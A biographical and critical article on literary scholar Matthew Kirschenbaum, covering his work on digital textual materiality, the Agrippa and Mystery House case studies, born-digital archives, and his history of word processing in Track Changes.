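# Matthew Kirschenbaum: a career studying writing technologies, from floppy disks to generative AI

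## Who is Matthew Kirschenbaum, and where has he worked?

Matthew Kirschenbaum is an American literary scholar who studies the machines and storage media people write with. He is Commonwealth Professor of Artificial Intelligence and English at the University of Virginia, and previously taught at the University of Maryland for more than two decades. His three books are about how digital writing survives on disks (*Mechanisms*, 2008), how authors took up the word processor (*Track Changes*, 2016), and what happens to literary heritage when writers leave files behind (*Bitstreams*, 2021). He has recently written a lot about AI. In his University of Virginia profile, he describes himself as a student of "texts and textual technologies in all their social and material forms".

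A few terms recur in his work. *Digital humanities* is research that uses computers to study literature, history and the arts, or that studies computing with the methods of those fields; Kirschenbaum mostly does the latter. *Textual scholarship* is the study of how people wrote, copied, printed and changed a text, and it relies on the physical versions that survive. For example, an editor might compare a poet's notebook with the first printed edition. *Born-digital* material was first created on a computer, like a novelist's word-processor files but unlike a scan of an old typescript. A *large language model* (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which also lets it produce text.

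### Albany, Virginia and the Blake Archive

Kirschenbaum earned a BA in English and history from the State University of New York at Albany in 1992. Kim (2023), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum Named Distinguished University Professor*, traces his work with digital media to those years, when one of his professors was experimenting with email and text-based virtual communities. He then earned an MA (1994) and a PhD (1999) in English from the University of Virginia.

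He also held two technical jobs there, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2002). From May 1995 to May 1997 he was a programmer and analyst at the Electronic Text Center, part of the university library. He encoded texts in SGML, a system of tags that show software which part of a file is a title, a stanza or a note. He also prepared archival-quality images, built websites and advised humanities scholars on their projects.

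In June 1997 Kirschenbaum became project manager of the William Blake Archive, an online edition of the English poet and artist's work edited by Morris Eaves, Robert N. Essick and Joseph Viscomi. Blake etched words and pictures together on copper plates and coloured the prints by hand, so copies of the same book differ and a plain transcription loses much of what is on the page. Kirschenbaum oversaw the encoding of the whole archive and the digital imaging of Blake's pages from transparencies and slides. He managed several thousand files, ran both the public website and a private one for testing, and wrote progress reports for the funders. Textual scholars ask which copy of a Blake book they are looking at and how it differs from the others. Kirschenbaum had to ask nearly the same thing about the archive's files, and his later research seems to have started there.

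### The dissertation

Kirschenbaum's doctoral dissertation, *Lines for a Virtual T[y/o]pography: Electronic Essays on Artifice and Information* (1999), consists of five linked essays and an installation in VRML, a file format for three-dimensional scenes on the web. Kim counts it among the first dissertations to exist solely online. Kirschenbaum had been speaking about electronic dissertations at conferences since 1996, and he chose the format to promote it as well as for convenience.

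"The Textual Condition of Electronic Objects" is the essay that matters most for what came later. In it, Kirschenbaum argued that an electronic text has a material make-up at the level of the computation itself, shaped by the platform, the interface, the data standards and the software version. He wanted an alternative to post-structuralism, which treats meaning as unstable and texts as open-ended. Critics of electronic literature in the 1990s relied heavily on that theory, and electronic text seemed to them to confirm it because it looked fluid, endlessly linked and without a fixed body. If two people open the same hypertext story in two releases of a program that handle links differently, then on Kirschenbaum's account they have something like two editions, and a scholar who writes about the story ought to record which one it was.

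The closing essay, "New Media, New Historicisms", centres on a review of *Remediation*, Jay David Bolter and Richard Grusin's book about how new media rework older ones. Kirschenbaum used the essay to call for serious documentary knowledge of information technology, which scholars would get from archives of the institutions behind the hardware and software. Scholars would therefore need to document both the object and the history of the industry that made it possible, and he went on to write a book on each.

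The other three essays are more about how information looks. In "A White Paper on Information" he argued that the rise of computer graphics and information design since the mid-1980s had made data a distinct kind of representation. "The Other End of Print" argues that graphic designers' printed pages did much to create and sell the popular image of cyberspace at a time when print was supposedly on its way out. "Lucid Mapping" defends aesthetics in interface design against the idea that a good interface should go unnoticed, and the VRML installation puts the essay's principles into practice.

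Kirschenbaum returned to the material argument in "Editing the Interface", published in 2002 in *TEXT*, an annual of textual studies. The Society for Textual Scholarship gave him its Fredson Bowers Memorial Prize for the best essay in the field in 2002–2003, probably for that piece.

### Kentucky and Maryland

His first teaching post after his doctorate was as an assistant professor at the University of Kentucky, from 1999 to 2001. He taught American literature, postmodern fiction, "Cybermedia," and a graduate course on electronic texts and images. He, Jerzy W. Jaromczyk and Amit Kumar also presented the Virtual Lightbox, software for scholars who work with images.

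In 2001 he moved to the University of Maryland as an assistant professor of English. He already had ties to two professors there, Neil Fraistat and Martha Nell Smith. Since 1996 he had been an associate editor of Romantic Circles, a scholarly website whose general editors included Fraistat, and an adviser to the Dickinson Electronic Archives, which Smith helped to run. Both had later invited him to give talks, and in 2000 he had joined the outside advisory board of the Maryland Institute for Technology in the Humanities (MITH).

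The university's College of Arts and Humanities, its libraries and its information technology office set up MITH, a research centre, in 1999 with a grant from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency. Smith was its first director and Fraistat succeeded her. The Electronic Literature Directory's *Matthew Kirschenbaum* entry describes MITH as "an applied thinktank for the digital humanities". Its work is applied in that people there build things such as online editions, tools for analysing large bodies of text, and archives of electronic literature and games.

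Kirschenbaum became associate director in 2007 and held the role for ten years. Kim credits him with helping to shape the community of scholars that formed around the centre, and says he brought more than $1 million in grants to Maryland as principal or co-principal investigator. Much of MITH's work in this period was close to his own research. It received a collection of early personal computers and software from the electronic writer Deena Larsen, and worked with the University of North Carolina on BitCurator, a set of digital forensics tools for archivists.

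Kirschenbaum founded Digital Cultures and Creativity and was its first director. In this programme, first-year students in Maryland's Honors College live and study together and make things such as digital music, video, games and electronic writing. (Kim's article mistakenly calls it "Design Cultures and Creativity".) He also founded a graduate certificate in digital studies to give students in the field a credential.

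In 2018 Kirschenbaum and Kari Kraus, a professor of information studies and English, founded BookLab, which combines a workshop, a library and a studio for letterpress, a method of printing by pressing paper against inked, raised type. Both had been teaching the history of the book and wanted students to try paper-making and printing. BookLab also had a small press, according to Rare Book School's biography, *Matthew G. Kirschenbaum*. It was called the Plaintxt Press, a play on the ".txt" ending of a plain text file.

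Kirschenbaum studies hard drives but is also interested in lead type. He explained the connection to Kim by saying that all technologies were once new, and that they share in "a fundamental human desire for permanence of expression". The first point is right and explains a lot about his career, since he asks the same questions about a disk that a book historian asks about a printed sheet. The second is too strong, because people have always written things they meant to throw away. In *Mechanisms* he examined one work that doesn't fit the claim, William Gibson's *Agrippa*, an electronic poem famous for encrypting itself once it has scrolled past the reader.

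Kirschenbaum held a National Endowment for the Humanities fellowship for the first half of 2005. In 2011 he won a Guggenheim Fellowship, a competitive American award for scholars and artists, for a book with the working title "Track Changes: Authorship, Archives, and Literary Culture after Word Processing", according to the University of Maryland's directory page, *Matthew Kirschenbaum*. In 2016 he gave the Rosenbach Lectures in Bibliography at the University of Pennsylvania, which were the basis of *Bitstreams*. *Zones of Control*, an 800-page collection on wargaming that he edited with Pat Harrigan, came out the same year. He chaired the board of the Society for the History of Authorship, Reading and Publishing from 2021 to 2025. In 2023 Maryland named him a Distinguished University Professor, its highest appointment for tenured faculty.

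### What "digital humanities" means

Many people outside the field know Kirschenbaum for three essays about its name, published in 2010, 2012 and 2014. He has called them an unplanned trilogy.

In his 2010 essay "What Is Digital Humanities and What's It Doing in English Departments?", Kirschenbaum described how the term "digital humanities" replaced "humanities computing" through a reference volume, a federation of scholarly associations and a funding programme at the NEH. He defined the field loosely, as a shared outlook on method with no commitment to particular texts or technologies.

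He then gave six reasons why English departments had been so hospitable to it. After numbers, text is the easiest data for computers to handle. Composition teachers had long worked with computers. Literary editors were rethinking their theory in the 1980s, just before the technology for electronic editions became widely available. Writers and critics were experimenting with hypertext fiction. English departments had opened themselves to cultural studies, which made digital devices a respectable subject for analysis. E-readers and mass digitisation, especially Google Books, had created new interest in reading by machine. Kirschenbaum had experienced several of these developments at Virginia, where he taught a computer-assisted composition class, had students write hypertexts and managed an electronic edition. He therefore knew some of this history first-hand, but he was also likely to see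 places like those he had worked in as central to it.

In "Digital Humanities As/Is a Tactical Term" (2012), Kirschenbaum gave up on defining digital humanities. His opening line, reproduced by the University of Maryland, states that nobody will ever know what digital humanities "is" because scholars do not want to know, "nor is it useful for us to know". By "tactical" he meant that people use the term to get things done. A department can use it to seek a new post, a centre to seek a budget, and a graduate student to find allies online. The term works partly because nobody has defined it precisely. Administrators recognise it and release money for it.

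By 2014 the label had attracted critics, and Kirschenbaum answered them in "What Is 'Digital Humanities,' and Why Are They Saying Such Terrible Things about It?" The abstract on his website lists their charges that digital humanists do not read, ignore theory and history, have nothing to offer on race, class or gender, are helping to dismantle the professoriate, and have imported Silicon Valley's faith in technical fixes. He replied that the critics were attacking a construct that exists mainly on blogs and Twitter, when they should have been criticising actual projects, papers and syllabuses. The distinction draws on a phrase of Rita Raley's, a scholar with whom he would later write about AI and universities. He also thought that treating the argument over the construct as a contest one side must lose was itself neoliberal and unhistorical.

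Kirschenbaum is right to reject the sweeping accusations against digital humanists. The Blake Archive, for example, contradicts the claim that they never deal with history. He is less convincing about money and jobs. If the term "digital humanities" is tactical and helps the people who use it win posts and budgets, a critic can reasonably ask what those posts and budgets displaced without examining any individual project. In his 2012 essay, Kirschenbaum concedes some points to the critics that he tries to take back in his 2014 essay.

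### The return to Virginia

Kirschenbaum returned to the University of Virginia as Commonwealth Professor of Artificial Intelligence and English, probably in the second half of 2025. Rare Book School dates the move to 2025, and the University of Maryland's *How Matthew Kirschenbaum Sees AI's Impact* (2025) still listed him as a Distinguished University Professor there on 5 May of that year. The note on his own website reads "As of January 2026", but that is when he updated the page, not necessarily when he started. The University of Virginia's profile gives no start date and credits him with 25 years at Maryland. He arrived there in 2001, so the "almost 25 years" in Price Lab's *Textpocalypse Now* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania notice for one of his talks, is closer.

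He had kept ties to Virginia through Rare Book School, an institute there that teaches the history of books and printing. He was on its faculty and had co-taught its course on born-digital materials. He had also long been interested in the subject in the first half of his new title. In December 1996, he read a paper called "The Poetics of Artificial Intelligence" to the Modern Language Association, the main American association for literary scholars. Tech Policy Press' *Matthew Kirschenbaum* page lists the book he is now finishing as *Textpocalypse: An Endgame for the Internet*, due from Bloomsbury Academic in 2027.

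## What did he show about how digital writing is stored and preserved?

Kirschenbaum objected in his dissertation, mostly on theoretical grounds, to the belief that digital text had no real physical existence, and for his book *Mechanisms* he looked at disks. Many critics of electronic writing held that belief in the 1990s. Words on a screen changed at a keystroke and vanished when someone switched off the machine, so critics described them as weightless and assumed that they left no trace. A 2008 review by Baetens, *Mechanisms. New Media and the Forensic Imagination*, lists what early theorists took for granted, including that electronic writing was ephemeral, always shifting and perhaps even authorless.

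He thought critics were wrong to look only at what appears on the screen. He called this habit "screen essentialism", a term that Whiki's *Kirschenbaum*, a set of reading notes on the book, credits to Nick Montfort, another scholar of digital media. Data on a disk are surprisingly hard to get rid of. Near the start of the book, Kirschenbaum describes how companies recovered data from hard disks damaged in the attacks of 11 September 2001.

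Similarly, when someone deletes a file from a hard disk, the operating system usually just marks the space as free. The data stay there until the computer overwrites them, which might take minutes or years. These remaining data are an example of *forensic materiality*, Kirschenbaum's term for the individual physical traces that writing leaves on a storage medium. He took the idea from criminal investigation. Drucker (2009) explains in *A Review of Matthew Kirschenbaum, Mechanisms* that it rests on the principle that no two physical things are ever exactly alike. Two disks may hold the same novel, letter for letter, and still carry different magnetic marks and leftover data from earlier use.

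*Formal materiality* is Kirschenbaum's term for the way software gives data a structure and behaviour that users experience as if the data were a physical object. A word processor, for example, shows a white page with margins and a bottom edge, but the page disappears if the user opens the same file in a plain text editor. He was interested in the jolt people feel when they switch programs like this, because it shows how much of what they took to be the document came from the software.

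His chapter on the hard drive helps to explain why so many critics thought digital text was immaterial. The drive's read/write head flies a few nanometres above a spinning disk and detects reversals in its magnetism. That signal is analogue and a little messy, but the electronics turn it into ones and zeros and correct the errors, so every copy of a letter looks perfect on the screen. In a passage quoted in *The Machine in the Text, and the Text in the Machine* (Portela, 2010), Kirschenbaum calls the computer an environment "built and engineered to propagate an illusion of immateriality". This is the best idea in the book because it explains what the critics had seen while rejecting their conclusion.

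Kirschenbaum wrote that digital writing could vanish without a trace, though this was "not the medium's norm but the special case". That was fair for the magnetic disks of 2008, but it is less true now because most laptops have solid-state drives, which often clear deleted data automatically.

### Mystery House

Kirschenbaum's first case study is *Mystery House*, a 1980 game for the Apple II home computer and the first known text adventure with pictures. He hoped that other scholars would copy his approach. John Aycock, a computer scientist at the University of Calgary, later repeated the work. His *Close Reading a Close Reading* gives the fullest account of what Kirschenbaum did and where he went wrong.

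Kirschenbaum began with a disk image from an online software collection. A disk image is a single file that holds the contents of a whole disk, including parts users don't normally see, such as the index of file locations and any old data in unused space. He opened the image in FishWings, a small program for inspecting Apple II disks, and found a file called MESSAGES that contained text from the game.

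He then compared the readable version of MESSAGES with a hex dump, which prints every byte of the raw data as a two-character code, with the matching letter beside it if there is one. An Apple II disk is divided into 256-byte sectors, and readers who can match the codes to the letters can read any sector, including those that don't belong to a current file.

In one sector Kirschenbaum found the name of a different game, *Dung Beetles*. Someone had used the floppy for that game before putting *Mystery House* on it, and the newer data had not overwritten all of the old. The finding, which Aycock accepts, shows that a disk can preserve evidence of its earlier use and that a literary scholar can find it with an ordinary PC. Drucker goes further and says that the evidence reconstructs a user's history and gaming habits, which is too much to infer from the name of one game.

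The find also blurs Kirschenbaum's two categories. The *Dung Beetles* data were an accident of one particular floppy, which makes them a forensic trace. But he read them in a file from a website, and anyone who downloads that file gets exactly the same trace.

Aycock found several mistakes in the rest of the analysis. Kirschenbaum described two files, HELLO and MYSTERY.HELLO, as text, but they are programs that start the game. He thought the word "BLOCK" in some filenames referred to a unit of disk space, but those files hold the drawings that made the game famous. He also overlooked a fragment of program code in the same sector where he found *Dung Beetles*.

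The most instructive error concerns the disk's index, which records the "last track" on which the computer had allocated space. Kirschenbaum took "last" to mean the highest-numbered. MESSAGES was on tracks 33 and 34, well above the recorded number, so he decided that some unknown program had put it there without updating the index. Aycock shows that "last" meant the most recent, and that the index did list both tracks as occupied. Kirschenbaum could have tested his theory by typing a few commands into an emulator, a program that imitates an old computer on a new one.

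Aycock also had trouble finding out which disk image Kirschenbaum had used. A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would have identified it. Kirschenbaum explains hashes elsewhere in the book but didn't give one for this image, so Aycock had to compare his own screen with the printed figures, sometimes through a jeweller's loupe. Kirschenbaum also wrote that a disk image represents every bit on the original disk, but the type he used leaves out the data that surround each sector.

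None of this changes the conclusion that someone reused the disk, but it makes the chapter a poor model for others. Aycock proposes that humanities scholars work with computer scientists as equals. He had already tried something like this with an archaeologist. In *Inspecting the Foundation of Mystery House*, Aycock and Biittner (2019) took the game's code apart and recovered fragments of its lost source code.

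### The versions of *Afternoon*

Michael Joyce's *Afternoon* is a hypertext story in which readers move between short passages by choosing words on the screen. Different choices produce different sequences, and critics had written a lot about that variation. Kirschenbaum studied a more ordinary kind. The story had come out in several editions, for different computers, and with different releases of Storyspace, the program that runs it.

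Kirschenbaum went to the Ransom Center, an archive at the University of Texas, to trace how Joyce had made and revised the work. The papers there included a manuscript page with a coffee stain. Drucker found Kirschenbaum's interest in the stain charming but close to fetishism. The page does support his point, though, because it shows that part of the history of a "purely electronic" story was on paper.

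His dissertation had already urged scholars to record which version of a work they read. For *Afternoon*, he now specified that they should record the edition, the Storyspace version, the type of computer and the operating system. Portela reproduces his example, which lists the fifth edition (1992), Storyspace Reader 1.0.7 and Windows XP. Without these details, two critics who disagree about the story can't tell whether they read the same text. The *Afternoon* case study is the most conventional of the three and perhaps the easiest for other scholars to use. Editors of printed books keep track of editions, and Kirschenbaum showed that they could do the same for software.

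### How *Agrippa* survived

*Agrippa* (1992) was an expensive art book by William Gibson, the artist Dennis Ashbaugh and the publisher Kevin Begos Jr. It came with a floppy disk containing a poem by Gibson, about 300 lines long, inspired by his father's photograph album. The poem scrolled up the screen once, in about twenty minutes, and the program encrypted it so that nobody could read it again, but the full text has been easy to find online ever since.

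In *Hacking 'Agrippa'*, an early version of the book's chapter, Kirschenbaum (2005) argued against the common assumption that hackers had broken the poem's encryption. He traced the online text to a file that someone calling himself Templar had posted to MindVox, a New York bulletin board, by the morning of 10 December 1992, only hours after the poem's public debut. Kirschenbaum said he could not reconcile two accounts of how Templar got the text. Begos believed that students had secretly filmed a screening at The Kitchen, a Manhattan arts space, while the man who ran MindVox hinted at a leak from inside the project.

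In June 2007, while Kirschenbaum was waiting for the proofs of *Mechanisms*, he received an email from "Rosehammer", one of Templar's collaborators, who had read the draft online. According to *No Round Trip*, by Kirschenbaum, Reside and Liu, the filming had taken place across town at the Americas Society, where Begos needed help to show his laptop's display on a big screen. Templar and his friends pointed a video camera at the laptop and sent the picture to a projector. Without telling Begos, they had also put a blank tape in the camera. Afterwards they played back the tape, copied out the poem by hand and posted it as plain text. Kirschenbaum added the correction in an appendix. At a 2023 Oxford symposium on *Agrippa*, several people involved in the debut publicly identified themselves for the first time (University of Oxford, 2023).

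In 2008, the collector Allan Chasanoff lent the University of Maryland an unused copy of the disk. Kirschenbaum worked on it with Doug Reside of MITH and Rob Maxwell from the university's information technology office. They write-protected the disk and copied every bit. The program crashed on several old Macintoshes but eventually ran in an emulator. It still encrypted the poem each time it ran, so they needed a fresh copy of the disk image for every viewing.

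They could now check Templar's online copy against the original. It was almost perfect, and the main difference was a quotation mark at the start of the poem. But the disk also played the click of a camera shutter and a gunshot at the matching lines, and a plain text file could not include these sounds. Anyone can now download the image from The Agrippa Files' *Disk Image (Bit-level Copy) of Agrippa Diskette Created from Original 1992 diskette*, along with fragments of leftover data from a few of its sectors.

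The program destroyed the readable text exactly as Gibson and Begos intended, so Baetens is wrong to conclude that the poem's self-destruction was impossible. The poem survived because a few people wanted a copy and thousands more passed it on. Kirschenbaum drew the better conclusion, that the social side of digital preservation matters at least as much as the technical side. But *Agrippa* had a famous author and a publicity campaign that was practically a challenge to hackers to steal it. Most files don't attract that kind of interest, so we can't infer much about their chances from its survival.

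### What reviewers thought

MITH's project page lists three major prizes that *Mechanisms* won in the 2009 round of awards: the Society for Textual Scholarship's Finneran Award, the DeLong Prize for book history from the Society for the History of Authorship, Reading and Publishing, and the Modern Language Association's prize for a first book. In a blog post, *DeLong Book History Prize* (2009), Kirschenbaum said he had been sure of finding readers in new media studies but much less sure about textual scholars and book historians, whose societies gave the first two prizes.

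Reviewers mostly praised the method. Baetens called the book a watershed but found it not always easy to read. Grigar (2010), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum, Mechanisms*, thought the book could help revive close reading across the humanities. Portela wrote that Kirschenbaum had found "a bibliographic rationale for the study of electronic objects" and had shown digital texts to be products of social history as well as code. Drucker wanted every course in the field to assign the book.

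Drucker also doubted that anyone would read these three works as literature if they weren't digital. Tabbi (2008), in *Locating the Literary in New Media*, admired the book but noticed that Kirschenbaum says very little about what Gibson's poem means. The passage he discusses at greatest length is about a stray dot after the last line, probably left there by email software. Scholars can learn a lot about transmission from a dot, and a bibliographer doesn't need a great poem. But *Agrippa* is about memory and a dead father, and a chapter on how it was meant to disappear could have made more of that.

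Drucker returned to the book with a theoretical objection in *Performative Materiality and Theoretical Approaches to Interface* (2013). She credited Kirschenbaum with rescuing the field from the idea that digital media are immaterial, but thought he should have defined things by what they do rather than what they are. In her view, a text comes into being each time someone reads it or a machine runs it. Her objection works against forensic materiality, which is about marks on a disk, but is weaker against formal materiality, which already concerns what software does with data. Drucker describes formal materiality as layout, design and literary style, which differs from Kirschenbaum's definition and suggests that he never made the term clear enough.

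### From the book to the archive

By the late 2000s, libraries were receiving writers' floppy disks and laptops along with their papers. Archivists who simply opened the files could change the dates on them or miss whatever the writer had deleted. Police investigators had already solved much of this problem because evidence has to reach a court unaltered.

In 2008 Kirschenbaum directed a project, funded by the National Endowment for the Humanities, that brought together staff from Maryland, the Ransom Center and Emory University. They visited one another's collections and wrote a paper on the born-digital parts of three literary archives. He then wrote *Digital Forensics and Born-Digital Content in Cultural Heritage Collections* (2010) with Richard Ovenden, a librarian at Oxford, and Gabriela Redwine, an archivist at the Ransom Center. The Council on Library and Information Resources, an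 American non-profit organisation, published the report. *From Bitstreams to Heritage* (Lee, Woods and colleagues, 2013) calls it a milestone in bringing forensics to libraries, archives and museums, but Kirschenbaum co-wrote that paper, so the assessment isn't independent.

The 2013 paper came out of BitCurator, which started in October 2011 with money from the Mellon Foundation. It explains how forensic tools support rules that archivists already follow. A complete disk image keeps a writer's files in their original order, however messy. Dates and system records help show where a file came from, and a log of each step shows who has handled it.

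The tools have limits. Software from retro-computing hobbyists, such as FishWings and the *Agrippa* emulator, often works better on old floppies than anything made for the police. Privacy is a harder problem, because a novelist who gives a laptop to a library may also be handing over letters she thought she had deleted years ago. Lee and colleagues say that institutions must prevent accidental disclosure, but deciding what a researcher may see requires an ethical judgment that better software can't replace.

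### *Bitstreams*

Kirschenbaum's 2016 Rosenbach Lectures became *Bitstreams: The Future of Digital Literary Heritage* (2021). A bitstream is the sequence of ones and zeros that makes up a digital file or a copy of a disk. In *Mechanisms* he had mostly studied works that people read on a computer. In *Bitstreams* he argued that almost all literature is digital for most of its life, including novels that end up on paper. In an interview for Maryland Today's *Digging Into Digital Lit, Bit by Bit*, he described a writer who drafts a novel on a laptop and emails it to an editor. They revise it and a designer lays it out, all on screen, and it becomes a physical object only when it is printed.

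Scholars have long studied crossed-out words in manuscripts to learn how writers work. If the drafts are files, someone has to save them, get them to an archive and keep them readable for another 50 or 100 years.

Toni Morrison's papers at Princeton include four floppy disks from the 1980s, when she was writing *Beloved*. On one of them Kirschenbaum found a file, BELOVED3.DOC, with a version of the novel's famous last lines that doesn't appear in any of the other drafts. This is also a good answer to Drucker's complaint about literary quality, because people read *Beloved* for reasons unrelated to the floppy disk but can still learn from it how Morrison worked on the novel.

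William Dickey's poems were in more danger of being lost. An American poet who died in the 1990s, he wrote some of his late work in HyperCard, an Apple program for linking screens of text and pictures. Apple stopped distributing it in 2004. Copies of the poems survived on disks belonging to Dickey's friend Deena Larsen, whose collection had gone to MITH. Kirschenbaum ran them on his own Macintosh SE, moved them to newer media and published 14 of them online for the first time.

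He also writes about Kamau Brathwaite, a Barbadian poet who used a Macintosh to set his later poems in large, jagged type of changing sizes, which he called his Sycorax video style. Unlike Dickey's poems, which need old software to run, Brathwaite's are available in ordinary printed books. But the computer's typefaces are part of how the poems work on the page, and an editor who kept only the words would lose much of each poem. An editor therefore needs to know what the old software did.

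The argument is weakest about the "future" in the subtitle. Morrison's drafts and Dickey's poems survived because somebody kept the floppy disks. A novelist who works in Google Docs may have no disk to leave. Google may well hold a detailed record of every change she made, but it is on the company's servers, where a library can't send an archivist to make a disk image. The library needs access to her account to get the drafts, ideally granted while she is alive.

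## What did he learn from writers who took up word processors?

Toni Morrison's floppy disks date from the years when American novelists were giving up their typewriters. Kirschenbaum had already written a history of that change, *Track Changes: A Literary History of Word Processing* (2016). Graduate students in English learn that Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* was the first literary work produced on a typewriter. The book began around 2011, when Kirschenbaum realised he didn't know who had written the first one on a word processor, as he recalled in The Boston Globe's *The qwerty history of the word processor* (2016). He also wanted to know what changed for the authors who switched.

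The book covers roughly 1964 to 1984, from the first machine IBM sold for "word processing" to the Apple Macintosh. Kirschenbaum went through John Updike's papers at Harvard and used the fonts to work out when Updike had moved to a word processor. He talked to dozens of writers and engineers, searched eBay for old computer magazines, and collected about two dozen obsolete machines to learn what they had been like to use. When his old Macintoshes broke down, a graduate student revived them by putting the circuit boards through a dishwasher, according to The New York Times' *A Literary History of Word Processing* (2011).

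The early candidates for the first writer to use a word processor included Stephen King and the crime writer Stuart Woods, according to The Deighton Dossier (2013), a blog about the British thriller writer Len Deighton. Then Deighton's biographer, Edward Milward-Oliver, wrote to Kirschenbaum and pointed him to London in the late 1960s.

### Len Deighton and the MT/ST

Kirschenbaum's 2013 Slate article *Len Deighton's Bomber, the first book ever written on a word processor* draws on emails from Deighton and his assistant, Ellenor Handley. *Bomber* (1970) follows a single British air raid in 1943 through dozens of characters on both sides. Deighton wrote his books out of sequence. He cut up typed pages and glued the pieces together in a new order, and Handley retyped the results. She mentioned to the IBM technician who serviced the typewriters that she had retyped some chapters dozens of times,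 and he said IBM had a machine that could help.

Deighton leased a Magnetic Tape/Selectric Typewriter (MT/ST), which IBM had designed for offices. The machine sold for $10,000 in the United States. It weighed 200 pounds, so workers removed a window from his house and lifted it in with a crane.

The MT/ST was an electric typewriter connected to a magnetic tape unit, and it had no screen. Each time Handley pressed a key, the typewriter printed the letter on paper and the tape unit recorded it. If she made a mistake, she backspaced and typed over it, which left a mess on the paper but only the correct letter on the tape. To make a clean copy, she put in a new sheet and pressed a button, and the machine typed out the text by itself at about 150 words a minute. Kirschenbaum compared this to a player piano in an interview with Meyer (2016), *How to Write a History of Writing Software*.

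If Deighton wanted to add a sentence mid-page, Handley could play the tape up to that point, stop it, type the sentence and restart it. The machine adjusted the line lengths as it went. Deighton had chosen the most expensive model, which had a second tape, so Handley could keep two pieces of text ready and combine them. She could also record marker codes and jump to marked passages, which helped her keep the technical details consistent. Each cartridge held about 24,000 characters, according to *Type Slowly*, Dylan Hicks's review of Kirschenbaum's book in the Los Angeles Review of Books. That is roughly 4,000 words, so a long novel took many cartridges.

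Agent Palmer's *Len Deighton's Bomber* quotes a note in the novel in which Deighton wrote that the tape had let him redraft many chapters more than twenty times. Deighton also credited Handley, who did much more than copy, with the cross-reference system that helped him find his way around the book.

Accounts differ on whether Deighton's machine arrived in 1968 or 1969. Kirschenbaum gave the year as 1968 in Slate, and the British Library's *A novel, a writing machine and a leafy square in London* (2013) follows him, but The Hedgehog Review's *Rise of the Machines*, a review of *Track Changes*, gives 1969. The best independent evidence is a photograph described in a Guardian review, which also ran in the South China Morning Post as *Track Changes looks at whether word processors have changed literature*. The photograph shows Deighton working on *Bomber* in 1968, with a thick cable running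 from a bulky typewriter in the foreground to a cabinet, so 1968 is the correct year unless the photograph is misdated.

### What counts as first

Deighton called *Bomber* "perhaps the first book to be entirely recorded on magnetic tape", a claim only about how the text was stored. The New Statesman (2026) repeated a report that it was the first book written on a computer, but the MT/ST was an electromechanical device that ran no software. Deighton also rarely typed on it. He drafted on an ordinary typewriter, and Handley retyped his pages onto the tape.

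Which writer counts as the first to use a word processor depends on whether the machine needs a screen and whether the author has to be the one using it. John Hersey wrote *My Petition for More Space* (1974) by hand, then edited and typeset it on a mainframe computer at Yale. The science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle was probably the first to compose and revise at a screen, in the late 1970s, and Kirschenbaum thinks the work was a novella called *Spirals*. After finishing his book, Kirschenbaum learned about Gay Courter, who wrote her bestseller *The Midwife* (1981) on an IBM System 6 that she and her husband had bought for their film company. It might be the first novel that an author wrote entirely on a screen, according to Carroll's *Save As*, an article in the University of Maryland's magazine.

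Kirschenbaum told Meyer that Deighton was in some sense the "truest" candidate. One reason is that I.B.M.'s MT/ST was the first product sold as a word processor. A better reason is Handley's role, because "word processor" could then also mean a person, usually a woman, whose job was to run the machine. *Bomber* shows how one person could write a book while another processed it.

### Pencil marks on clean pages

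By 1984, between 40 and 50 per cent of American authors were using word processors, according to publishers' figures cited in The New Republic. Popular novelists generally switched first, partly because they needed to produce a lot of copy. Many literary authors were slower to switch, and some hid that they had.

Kirschenbaum told the University of Maryland in 2025 that some novelists in the 1980s had added disclaimers to their books, explaining that they had recently bought a computer but that the book was still 100 per cent human-written. In a story repeated by The New Republic's reviewer, the novelist Gish Jen told The New York Times in 2011 that fellow writers at the Iowa Writers' Workshop had pencilled unnecessary corrections onto their printouts to make them look more authentic. Bonnie MacBird had a choice of fonts on an experimental Xerox computer when she was writing the screenplay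 for *Tron*. She insisted on Courier, which looks like typewriting, because she thought film studios would be more interested in a script that looked typewritten.

Before word processors, a perfect page usually meant that a typist had made a fair copy, while crossings-out showed that an author had worked on the text. Word processors could produce a perfect page at any stage, so the students at Iowa added crossings-out by hand as evidence of their work.

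Other writers worried about how word processors affected the writing itself. The poet Louis Simpson complained that a word processor "enables you to think you are writing when you are not", because nothing on the screen ever seems final.

### Did the machines change literature?

The machines changed how authors worked. Kirschenbaum explains this with "suspended inscription", a term he takes from the media scholar Daniel Chandler. It means the text is stored separately from any printed copy, so the author can keep changing it without retyping the rest. The novelist Stanley Elkin said his machine's search function even helped him with plot, because he could look up something he had written 200 pages earlier and build on it. Salman Rushdie, who switched in the 1990s, found he revised much more.

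The effect on the books themselves is less clear. Kirschenbaum writes in his conclusion that he was tempted to generalise that word processors led to longer books, shorter sentences, longer sentences or more prolific authors, but found a convincing counterexample each time. Yet he calls the move to digital writing "an event of the highest significance in the history of writing", in a passage quoted in The New Atlantis's review. The book supports that claim for the labour of writing, but not for literary style.

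Brian Dillon, who wrote his Guardian review of the book with a fountain pen, concluded that writing "happens in the head after all". The New Atlantis reviewer replied that we can't rewind history and make Dillon write the same review on a laptop. Scholars could still compare what many authors published before and after they switched to word processors, and Kirschenbaum's research into when they switched would help. He hadn't set out to do this himself, telling The New York Times in 2011 that he was less interested in the effect on style than in recovering the early history. The lack of a pattern in his book is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one.

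The reviewer of *Track Changes* for *Technology and Culture*, a history of technology journal, complained more broadly that the book was "largely descriptive" and that Kirschenbaum was more concerned with collecting authors' stories than with questioning them. The reviewer made an exception for chapters 7 and 8, on women's labour. There Kirschenbaum shows that management consultants of the 1970s thought secretaries wasted time by moving around the office and doing many different jobs. The consultants recommended putting typists in word-processing centres, where managers could measure their output. Some of these centres were hot and windowless. Meanwhile Evelyn Berezin, an engineer whose company made a rival to the MT/ST, advertised her machine in the feminist magazine *Ms.* as a way out of dead-end secretarial work.

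Portela (2016), in *Processing Words, or Suspended Inscriptions Written with Light*, also thought Kirschenbaum was "perhaps too careful" about generalising, but he saw the storytelling as a method. Each episode puts a particular machine in a room with the people who built it, sold it or wrote on it, so readers can see the technical and social history together. This explains well why the book is so enjoyable, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because readers can learn how Deighton worked from a well-told scene and still not know how typical he was.

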